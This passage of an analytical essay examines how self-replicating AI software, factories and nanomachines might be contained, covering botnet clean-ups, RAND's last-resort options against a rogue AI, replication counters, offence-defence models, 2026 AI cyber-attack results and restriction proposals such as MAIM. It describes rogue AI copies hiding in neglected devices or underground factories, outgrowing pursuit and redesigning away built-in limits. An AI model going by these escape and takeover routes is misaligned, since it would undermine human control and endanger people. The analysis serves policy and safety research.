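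Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers, but these countries did not remove Conficker detectably faster than others. Some providers may have ignored the warnings because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous, though its presence showed that a machine was open to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records.

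Police had more success with Emotet, another large botnet. They seized its servers in January 2021, and in April they used its own update system to delete it from infected computers. By November a new version was spreading. Even so, the operation showed that defenders who capture a botnet's central control system can use it to remove the malware.

The Conficker worm became almost harmless once its creators could no longer send it instructions. An AI replicator may not rely on a command system like this. An AI agent can make its own plans, so cutting its communications would leave each copy able to act. But most Conficker infections were on the networks of consumer internet providers, whose customers had little reason to notice an idle worm. A large AI model needs expensive chips, and the owners of those chips usually employ people to look after them. A worldwide clean-up might therefore remove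 large models from data centres fairly quickly, while small models on neglected household devices could last as long as Conficker did.

### Last resorts against software

If ordinary clean-up failed, governments might consider more drastic options. Vermeer (2025) examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. The scenario is that an AI system has spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. In principle, one country could use any of them quickly and without asking other countries.

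The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which drives damaging currents through power lines and electronics. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 affected street lights in Hawaii, more than a thousand kilometres away. Using this method against a worldwide replicator would take many explosions and would damage the power grids that hospitals, water pumps and food supplies depend on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack on them. Copies deep underground with their own generators might survive, and a hidden factory is likely to be built this way.

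The second is to shut down the internet worldwide. Most payments, deliveries and communications would stop, and defenders would lose their means of sharing warnings and sending out repairs. No single party could do this, because the internet consists of many thousands of separately owned networks. A complete shutdown would bring g close to zero for software, but it would not remove any copies. Defenders who could still remove 120 copies a day would need six weeks to clear 5,000, and they would have to find them without the internet. Any copy they missed could start spreading again once connections returned.

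The third option is to release specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system. Such a program could find and delete copies, or spread through the same computers and use up the processing power the copies need. It would do much less immediate damage than the other two options. But it would have to break into other people's machines and multiply at least as fast as its target, so a faulty one would be a second rogue replicator. The rogue system might also learn to avoid or capture it.

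According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of the three options is reliable and that each could do catastrophic damage to everyone else. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest such wild options as if they were viable. Narrower measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, would do far less harm, but defenders would need to know where the copies are.

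Governments would also have to know who had attacked them. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack. According to RAND, they learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. Other countries would presumably be far more willing to shut down their networks to stop a system that belonged to nobody than to help one rival against another.

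### Factories and microscopic machines

Factories are easier to remove than software because they are large and slow to build or move. If their number doubles every year, defenders have to destroy more than half of them each year to reduce their number. That is a modest task with ten known sites but a very large one with a million. A saved copy of the software also can't replace a destroyed factory in an hour, because somebody has to make or smuggle in the machinery again.

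Microscopic replicators would combine the speed of software with the ability to consume physical materials. Engineers who write about nanotechnology have long worried about "grey goo", tiny robots that turn living things into more robots. Nobody has built one, but Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly they could spread and how much warning people would get.

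Freitas estimates that the smallest workable robot would contain about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to copy itself. If food and energy were always within reach, a single robot and its copies could use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours. Robots drifting on the wind from one release point would need about a month to spread around the world, but an attacker who released them at a million places could reduce this to 40 minutes.

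Heat is a much stronger limit. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly as much as burning three litres of petrol. Robots that worked too quickly would boil or burn the plants they were trying to eat. The Earth can radiate more heat only by becoming warmer, so a faster attack is also a more visible one:

| Average warming of the Earth's surface | Minimum time for the last doubling |
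|---|---|
| 4 °C | about 20 months |
| 19 °C | about 4 months |
| 92 °C, when water boils | about 12 days |

Robots that used a tenth of the energy could finish in a tenth of the time while causing the same warming. Freitas considers such efficiency unlikely in early designs, since natural enzymes have had billions of years to become efficient and still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon that plants capture.

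Freitas estimates that very slow robots would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year just to outpace the regrowth of plants. This is the removal condition again, applied to plants instead of robots.

Freitas concludes that watchful authorities could detect every scenario early, meaning before most of the biosphere is gone. In the 19 °C case, on Freitas's figures, a single robot could produce about 50 million tonnes of robots in under two hours. Heat would then begin to limit growth, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Although 50 million tonnes is only 0.001% of all living matter, people would have to start a defence against a population that was already enormous. Sensors that detected the robots themselves, or local heat, could give an earlier warning than the Earth's average temperature. Freitas calculates that robots feeding on methane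 across the deep ocean floor would noticeably warm the water above them once their worldwide mass reached 20,000 tonnes.

Defenders would still have to destroy the robots after detecting them, and the defences Freitas has in mind use nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* acknowledges that effective countermeasures would take significant effort to develop. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who has warned about self-replicating technology, objected that a worldwide shield of this kind would itself be too dangerous to use.

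The heat limit does little to restrain the factory in a disused mine, which could win a war long before it warmed the planet. Freitas's robots also depend on living things for carbon and energy. Ordinary rock contains far too little usable energy to power them, so microscopic robots could not consume the Earth's crust.

### Limits built in beforehand

Designers could avoid some of this work by building replicators that stop by themselves. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, takes the idea from human cells, which lose a little of the ends of their chromosomes each time they divide and usually stop after about 50 divisions. In his design, a row of blank memory cells leads to the machine's instructions. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one memory cell from its row and gives its offspring a row of the same reduced length. Once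 the rows are used up, neither machine can make another copy.

If every machine makes r offspring in each of i rounds, the final population is

(1 + r)^i

With two offspring per round and 13 rounds, this gives about 1.6 million machines. With one offspring per round, reaching the same number takes 20 or 21 rounds. (For 24 rounds of two offspring the formula gives 282 billion, a third less than Ellery's own figure of 424 billion.)

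Making two offspring per round requires a second counter, and Ellery points out that a fault in it could allow unlimited replication, as in cancer. His backup is a computer virus that activates if a machine starts making a third offspring. It overwrites the weights of the machine's neural networks with a set that can do little except output its own values, so the machine can no longer reproduce. Setting all the weights to zero would be simpler, but Ellery worries that tiny metal whiskers might grow across the gaps in the circuits and reconnect them.

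Even rare faults matter in such a large population. Suppose the counter has a one in a million chance of failing each time a machine makes a copy. Over 1.6 million copies, the chance of at least one failure is about 80%, and the descendants of the faulty machine could go on multiplying after all the others had stopped. If a second safeguard had the same failure rate and failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same copy would be less than two in a million over all 1.6 million copies. But a single design flaw could disable both safeguards.

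*To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) also proposes making replicators depend on scarce materials. Machines on the Moon would need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from its south pole, and whoever controlled that supply could stop them by cutting it off. Outsiders could similarly stop a hidden factory that depends on imported chips by withholding them. A supply cut works slowly if the machines have a stockpile, and it fails if they find a substitute or seize the source. The paper also proposes error-correcting codes to keep the machines from evolving, and fixed neural networks to keep them from learning. A probe at another star has no central supplier, and Ellery says that error correction is the only one of these safeguards that would suit it.

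All these limits work better against accidents than against enemies. The holder who sends machines to a disused mine can leave out the counter. A thief could remove it, and a replicator capable of redesigning itself might do the same. If the machines vary, the limits can also be lost without anyone intending it, because machines that escape them will leave more descendants. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* expects selection among AI agents to undermine alignment in this way, much as cancer escapes the body's defences.

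Even a limit that works perfectly may allow too many copies. If each of the 1.6 million machines were a complete factory, they could easily overpower rivals with only a thousand. Other holders would therefore need to know how many rounds of copying a design allows, as well as whether it has a counter.

### Pursuit between the stars

If a holder's machines break out at a star ten light-years away, people on Earth see it ten years later, and a force that leaves at once at half the speed of light takes another 20 years to get there. If the machines double in number every year, they could double 30 times before the force arrives and be about a billion times as numerous.

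For a star d light-years away and a ship travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light, the delay in years is

d × (1 + 1/v)

Faster ships are of limited help. At 90% of the speed of light, the force arrives after 21 years. At the speed of light itself, it would arrive after 20, by which time the machines could have multiplied a millionfold. A slower replicator is much easier to stop. With a doubling time of five years, the machines would have multiplied only 64-fold by the time the force arrived at half the speed of light.

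Whether the machines can multiply a billionfold depends on the materials. If a 100-tonne factory needs 1,000 tonnes of rock to copy itself, as in the earlier example, a billion of them need about as much rock as a single asteroid ten kilometres across contains. A shortage of chips or of some rare element might stop them much sooner. But some machines may already have left. A probe that set out five years after the breakout, also travelling at half the speed of light, would be 12.5 light-years from the star when the force arrived there.

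The force would have to be strong enough to defeat an enemy that had kept growing during the force's 20-year journey. Bringing factories to build more weapons on arrival would not help much unless those factories doubled faster than the enemy's. The defending forces, like the monitors described earlier, would therefore need to be at the star already.

One proposal is to station hunter probes in every system to wait for unauthorised replicators and destroy them while they are few. If hunters noticed a breakout when it reached a thousand factories and needed a year to attack, they would face two thousand factories, whereas the force from Earth would face a billion. However, filling the Galaxy with hunters would require self-replicating probes. Ellery cites the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that releasing self-replicating machines across the Galaxy would be so irresponsible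 that no intelligent species would do it. Their objection also applies to hunters, which would be armed.

The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan has modelled a galaxy in which some probes prey on others. He wanted to know whether predators could explain why nobody has seen alien probes. His starting point was a pair of equations that ecologists use for animals such as hares and lynxes, where x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

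dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

The prey multiply at a rate a, and the predators wear out at a rate d. Predators destroy prey, and multiply by consuming them, at rates that depend on how often the two meet, with b setting the rate of destruction and c the rate at which predators multiply. The populations balance at d/c prey and a/b predators. If 10% of the predators wear out each year (d = 0.1) and c is 0.0001, the balance is at 1,000 prey. If the prey multiply twice as fast, there are twice as many predators at balance but still 1,000 prey.

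Forgan added travel between stars and found that large numbers of both predator and prey probes usually survived, so predators are a poor explanation for the absence of alien machines. Predators that depended on their prey would also be poor guards, because they would start to die out when replicators became rare and could leave a few replicators to multiply again.

Hunters that built themselves from asteroids and ran on starlight would not have this weakness and could, in principle, pursue the last replicator. But a shortage of prey would no longer limit their numbers. Their designers could give them one of Ellery's counters, though hunters that had used up their rounds of copying could not replace their losses in a long war.

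## Whether the side that strikes first wins

Hunting down a replicator takes time, and its owner can use that time to attack. Herd assumes that such an attack would probably win. The outcome depends on the weapons, the attacker's goal, and how much of the victims' forces survives.

### Why there is no single balance

Striking first can be attractive because attacking may take fewer resources than defending, or because an early strike may destroy forces the victim would otherwise use. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) separate these two reasons in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, and define an offence-defence balance only for a particular aim, form of conflict and set of opponents. Nuclear weapons, for example, give attackers an enormous advantage because no country can reliably stop a large missile attack on its cities. But striking first gains very little against a country whose missile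 submarines survive, because that country can destroy the attacker's cities in return.

The attacker's goal matters just as much, because the same weapons can make it easy to ruin a rival but very hard to disarm one. Suppose a rival has 100 military and industrial sites, and each missile has an independent 90% chance of destroying its target. A hundred missiles, one per site, would destroy about 90 sites, which would ruin most countries, but the chance of destroying all 100 is about one in 38,000. That chance rises to 37% with two missiles per site and 90% with three. If the attacker doesn't know where five of the sites are, extra missiles don't help destroy those five.

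Conquest is different again, because the attacker has to capture the sites intact and hold them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites a rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times as large as the defending one. Lohn finds no consensus on whether attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, though many people believe they do. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that a single AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

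Two rivals, A and B, also have two balances between attack and defence, one for A attacking B and one for B attacking A. Suppose A must spend $2 to overcome each $1 of B's defences, while B can overcome $5 of A's defences with $1. For A, $1 spent on attack cancels 50 cents of B's defences, but $1 spent on defence cancels only 20 cents of B's attack. For B, $1 spent on attack cancels $5 of A's defences, and $1 spent on defence cancels $2 of A's attack. Both get more for their money by preparing to attack, even though attacking B takes twice as much money as defending it.

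### Who is ready first

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the contest as a race in their model of what they call the polarity problem. Two AI systems develop in the same way, but one, the laggard, starts later than the other, the leader. Each can prepare an attack that permanently disables an unprotected rival, or a defence that stops every attack once it is complete. AT is the time an attack takes to prepare, DT is the time a defence takes, and LT is the laggard's delay. The leader's attack succeeds if

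AT < DT + LT

and the laggard's attack succeeds if

AT + LT < DT

Here are some invented values, in weeks:

| AT | DT | LT | Leader attacks | Laggard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | succeeds (10 < 14) | fails (18 > 6) |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | fails (10 > 8) | fails (12 > 6) |
| 10 | 30 | 8 | succeeds (10 < 38) | succeeds (18 < 30) |

In the second row, neither side can win by attacking. The case in the third row is the most dangerous, because a leader that chooses peace can lose to a laggard that attacks, even if the leader starts work on a defence immediately.

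A hidden holder usually starts as the laggard, at least in number of machines, so its attack has to meet the harder condition. Secrecy helps it, because the leader may not prepare a defence until it knows it has a rival. If the leader waits w weeks, the laggard succeeds when AT + LT < DT + w. In the first row, the leader would have to wait more than 12 weeks for the attack to succeed. But if the hidden holder's systems overtake everyone else's in intelligence, it may become the leader.

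Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that defences will take longer to prepare than attacks, and that the lag will be longer than the attack time. Either condition would let the leader win. But a system has more reason to defend itself if it doesn't know whether it is the leader, or if it has many rivals, because to win by attacking it would have to defeat them all. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of defeating each rival has a 92% chance of defeating all of them if there are eight, but only a 37% chance if there are ninety-nine. More rivals increased the fear of attack in the earlier first-strike game, but in this model they also make an attack less likely to work. This protection disappears if all ninety-nine run the same software and share its flaws.

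The model assumes that a finished defence works against everything, which no real defence does. It also leaves out bargaining and treats each contest as a single round.

### Attacks by domain

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, rate the main ways an AI system might attack. They used AI to help write the survey and call the ratings speculative.

| Domain | Rating today | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
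|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favours attack | New pathogens | Faster detection and vaccines |
| Cyber | Moderately favours attack | Automated search for flaws | Automatic repair, proven software |
| Physical | Depends on the situation | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure |
| Information, mass audiences | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Propaganda on a large scale | Automated fact-checking |
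| Information, individuals | Unclear | Persuasion tailored to one person | AI advisers that spot manipulation |

The biological rating agrees with a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which suggests that attackers have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. But a pathogen kills people without damaging machines, so a pandemic won't disarm a holder whose AI systems can retaliate without human help. A cyberattack may disable a data centre but can't easily reach a factory with no outside connection.

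Barten and Martin also state a "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then defences in the other domains are useless. This is true almost by definition, but it means that defences must be counted separately for each domain. Three independent layers that each stop 70% of attacks let through 2.7%. If an attacker tries all five domains and each has three such layers, the chance that at least one attack gets through is 13%. If one domain has only one layer, the chance rises to 37%, most of it from that domain. Defenders should therefore strengthen their weakest domain first.

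Defenders must also obey laws that an attacker can ignore. A rogue system can take over other people's servers, spend stolen money and blackmail officials. A defensive system run by a company may have little right to act beyond its clients' computers. A police system must wait for a crime in its own territory, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. If a rogue system builds up its forces without breaking any law, the defenders may have no legal way to stop it.

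Barten and Martin acknowledge that lawful defenders may have more money, staff and public trust, and can work openly with the authorities. Governments can change their laws, so a hundred holders could agree in advance on when inspectors may enter a site or disable a machine. The legal handicap matters most when an attack lasts only hours, because nobody can negotiate new powers that quickly. In a comment on the survey, Herd called such defences a stopgap that might provide months or years of extra safety.

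### When both sides spend more

AI lets attackers and defenders do more of everything, so it matters who gains when both expand equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a system with N software flaws, of which the attacker finds a and the defender finds and repairs d. If they search independently, the average number of flaws left for the attacker to use is

a × (N − d) / N

For a system with ten flaws, this gives:

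| Flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use | Chance that it can use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The average rises until each side finds half of the flaws, and then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The last column, which follows from the same assumptions, shows that if an attacker needs only one flaw to get in, the defender gains almost nothing until it has found nearly all of them. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so the defender has to find them faster than they appear.

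On land, extra spending by both sides starts to help the defender at a much lower level. Suppose a border has ten crossing points with room for one attacking division each, and each defending division can stop three attacking ones. If each side has one division, the defender has to spread its troops evenly along the border, and 0.7 of a division breaks through where the attacker concentrates. With two divisions each, 0.8 of a division gets through. With three each, 0.3 gets through, and with four each, none does.

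Missile defence is an exception. If defenders fire two interceptors at every missile and each has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through, which is 4 out of 100 or 4,000 out of 100,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones might do better because they can hover and attack several targets in turn, but they call this uncertain. Self-replicating factories could multiply both sides' arsenals a thousandfold, and which side benefits might depend on the weapons they build.

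### Has the balance changed much before?

Some writers argue that large shifts in the balance between attack and defense are rare. The share of people who die in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without giving hackers control of the internet, and much cheaper gene sequencing has not led to a noticeable rise in biological attacks. One explanation is that every attacker also has something to defend, so a technology that makes attack easier also leaves its users more exposed.

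But deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance. Cannon made castle walls much less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders hold their trenches in the First World War. Nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a country, yet no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war. People seem to have adapted to such changes in the past, but they needed time, which a rogue holder might not give its rivals. We can also learn little from this history about a weapon that a small group could use, since one person with modern weapons can kill far more people than one person with a sword.

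A greater advantage for attackers may not always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because they then need expensive forces to deter attacks and the wars that do happen are large. If attackers have a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker, though even a quick war can be very harmful if the loser never recovers.

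### AI in cyber conflict in 2026

Cyber conflict offers the most evidence, since attackers and defenders already use capable AI. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving some large American firms early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they could find flaws before attackers did. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with Chinese firms that couldn't use the model. The 13 more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and were no slower to fix flaws that others reported to them. The share of their flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

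That last figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because doubling the number of disclosures would halve the share even if attackers did as much as before. The number of flaws that attackers used did not change relative to large firms outside China. Mosk's results therefore show that the extra disclosures did not help attackers much, but they are weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. They also cover a case in which only the defenders had the best model.

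That advantage may not last. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the company Vals tested AI models on attacking simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73% of the attack goals, compared with about 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

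Attack capabilities have also improved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

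Real attackers are automating too. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that in November Google described the first case its threat analysts had seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws without human involvement. The attackers' systems compare software before and after a repair to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief analyst said attackers mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale. Mosk measured how quickly firms released repairs but not how quickly their customers installed them, so the study could not show whether customers became safer.

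Defenders can also exploit AI's weaknesses. The security company Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as fake log-in details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers (The Straits Times, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*). Horizon3 finished this research by June, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may be harder to fool.

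The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will benefit first, while slow-moving organisations are still adopting AI, and that defenders will gain the advantage later. That fits the scaling model and the evidence so far. But a hundred holders would first have to survive the period when attackers have the advantage.

### Hidden forces work both ways

In Herd's scenario, hiding protects an attacker from retaliation, but its victims can hide too. What happens depends on whose forces the other side can find:

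| | Attacker's forces are findable | Attacker's forces are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Victims' forces are findable** | Whoever strikes first may win | The attacker may win with little to fear |
| **Victims' forces are hidden** | The victims can retaliate | Neither side can finish the other |

Herd's scenario is in the top right. Nuclear powers with submarines are in the bottom left, since their forces are hard to find but their cities are not. If both sides hide everything, the victims can't punish the attacker effectively, but the attacker can't eliminate them either. The attacker may start a long war against rivals who are also building in secret.

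Hidden forces therefore reduce both the punishment for attacking and the reward. In the earlier deterrence example, the chance of punishment needed to deter an attacker rose from 91% to 98% when the attacker had hidden backups. If its victims' hidden forces also cut the value of a successful attack from 110 to 20, the chance needed falls to 83%.

Victims don't have to hide everything. If they hide 20 launchers and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the attacker has only a 12% chance of finding them all. One surviving launcher could threaten a capital city, but it would hardly matter to an attacker with a thousand scattered factories.

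Like the refuges described earlier, these reserves conflict with inspection. One compromise is to declare every factory and hide only finished weapons that can't replicate. Inspectors could count the weapons as they left the factory without learning where they went, much as other countries can know how many submarines a navy has without knowing where they are. But such a force doesn't grow by itself, so its owners would have to build more weapons if a rival's defences improved.

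### Evidence that would shift the odds

Better measurements could settle part of the dispute. In cyber conflict, researchers could have two AI systems search the same software independently. If each finds 100 flaws and 80 are the same, there are probably about 100 × 100 / 80 = 125 flaws in total, of which the searches missed five. If only ten are the same, there are probably about 1,000 flaws, of which they missed 810. The first result would suggest that defenders can soon find nearly all the flaws, and the second that attackers would keep an advantage for much longer. The two systems would have to work differently, since similar ones might find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

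In biology, the advantage of striking first depends mainly on how fast an outbreak spreads compared with how fast defenders respond. If infections double every four days, 100 cases become about 1,100 in two weeks and over three million in 60 days. Reliable protection within two weeks would greatly weaken the case for striking first with a pathogen, while a vaccine that took two months would come too late for millions of people.

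The most important evidence about retaliation would come from exercises in which one side hides its forces and the other searches for them with the best available AI. A first strike would become much more tempting if the searchers could reliably find every submarine and buried launcher at once. If they kept missing even a few, the hiding side could wait before responding to an alarm without losing its ability to retaliate.

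## Whether to restrict replication early

A first strike becomes harder to survive as more parties can launch one. Several writers therefore want to limit self-replication while only a few parties are close to achieving it. Their critics think such limits would be dangerous in themselves and would probably fail.

### Why it is easier to act early

A developer can take down a published model's download page, but people keep the copies they already have and can remove the safety training from them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares such releases to publishing a recipe for a biological weapon. A government can lift a ban on publishing models if it comes to regret it, but it can do very little about models that developers have already published.

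Theft has the same effect, and it becomes more likely as more developers hold the weights. Suppose five developers have the weights of a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft reaches 50% after 2.7 years. With two developers, that takes 6.8 years. Unlike a stolen nuclear weapon, stolen weights can be copied, so a thief can run as many copies as they have chips for.

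Every new holder also needs watching. If holders inspect one another in pairs, nine holders form 36 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. A joint inspectorate would avoid most of this work, but the holders would have to agree to create it. If each is 95% likely to accept a given treaty, independently of the others, the chance that all accept is 63% with nine holders and 0.6% with a hundred.

The drawback of restricting replication early is that the evidence of danger is weakest then. Governments rarely give up something valuable to prevent a disaster that has shown no sign of happening, and by the time the signs are clear, too many parties may hold self-replicating systems for restrictions to work.

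### What the proposals would restrict

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd hopes that the first people to control AGI will be alarmed enough to cooperate. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on developing AGI or passing it on, and use their own AGI to enforce it. They would also share its benefits widely, hoping to get other governments to agree, "at least on paper". Finally, they would work out how to give an AI system good values and let it take charge before a ruthless person could.

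One reader objected to the last step because nobody could correct the system if its values turned out to be wrong. The reader preferred a system that follows instructions, perhaps from a United Nations commission. Such a system could be corrected, but someone might take control of the commission.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) raises a more general worry, that a civilisation might invent a technology that destroys it. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

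He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably stop states from doing them, and people have a wide range of motives. Preventing devastation would require much stronger policing if small groups could make the weapon, and stronger global governance if the weapon rewarded states for striking first. Hidden replicators might require both.

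Bostrom also considers restricting particular technologies, though he doubts that a general halt would be feasible or desirable. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI systems monitor the feeds for signs of a forbidden weapon. He discusses the danger that such a system could be abused and does not recommend building one now.

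Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium and a national project to win a monopoly. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also argue that a monopoly project would be visible to satellites, and that rivals would attack it before it succeeded.

*Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes restraining rival states through deterrence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any project that might give a rival dominance or escape human control. It would begin by spying, then sabotage the project secretly, for example by corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and eventually bomb the data centre. To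 avoid a wider war, states would explain in advance what might provoke each step and build their data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify them.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project by burying it, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Their argument applies to the enormous sites that train the most advanced models, and hiding 10,000 chips in a mine would be much easier. The paper also says that satellite images easily reveal undeclared data centres, but Epoch AI admits that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. MAIM might therefore restrain a race between superpowers without deterring a hidden replicator.

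The non-proliferation part of the strategy is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, require owners to report every resale or move, and check that owners destroy retired chips. Chips might need regular permission to keep working, and might shut down in a forbidden country. Developers would guard their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and an international agreement would ban publishing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

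Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to keep model weights from superpowers, because they think doing so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers that American companies depend on. Their plan, which they call the Multipolar Strategy, leaves several powerful actors holding weights.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and wants much tighter limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that many existing models exceed. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep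 using today's AI systems.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone favors restricting launches. Stone argues that people can still ensure that no future star system becomes more powerful than the government above it, but will lose this chance if settlers leave too soon. The essay also mentions giving up on settling the Galaxy and expanding only in digital worlds, using the physical universe as a source of raw materials. Somebody would still have to control the machines that collected those materials.

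The essay does not say who would enforce a delay. Governments already have a legal basis for doing so, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes them responsible for authorising and supervising private missions. They also have time, since the forecast Stone cites gives a one in four chance of an interstellar mission by 2116.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
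| Herd's moratorium | Developing AGI or passing it on | The first holders, using their own AGI |
| Bostrom's remedies | Any capability that could devastate civilisation | Much stronger police and a global authority |
| MAIM | Attempts to dominate through AI | Rival states, through sabotage |
| Non-proliferation | Advanced chips and dangerous weights | Export authorities and AI developers |
| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs, chip clusters and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China |
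| Stone's delay | Interstellar launches | Probably the states that license launches |

None of these proposals has a specific rule for autonomous factories, although Herd's and Bostrom's would cover them in principle. Holders could agree that no site may make all its own parts, so that every factory must import something essential, such as chips, from suppliers everyone can watch. A hidden factory that kept to this design could grow only as fast as its owner could smuggle in the missing part. Accepting this rule now would require little sacrifice because nobody has a complete self-replicating factory.

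### What the nuclear record suggests

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and almost every country has joined. Five of the nine had tested weapons before the treaty existed, and it recognises them as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

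The treaty was only part of the reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. Countries such as Germany and Japan had less need for their own because the United States promised to defend them. Still, the history of nuclear weapons shows that a dangerous technology can spread to far fewer countries than experts expect, even when many others could afford it.

The treaty also contains a bargain like Herd's, since members without weapons are entitled to receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, but more than fifty years later the world still has about 12,000 warheads. States that joined a moratorium on AGI might expect the first holders of AGI to treat their promises the same way.

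Self-replicators would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large and unusual plants to make, and a finished bomb can't produce another one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would still restrain other countries if a tenth acquired nuclear weapons, but if the weights of a dangerous model leak once, everyone may soon have them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and even nine holders of self-replicators might be too many if these systems rewarded a first strike more than nuclear weapons do.

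### How long the opportunity may last

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models with freely available weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, ten years after Ireland first proposed such an agreement. Negotiating over a particular model would take too long, so an agreement would have to cover future models as soon as they crossed some limit.

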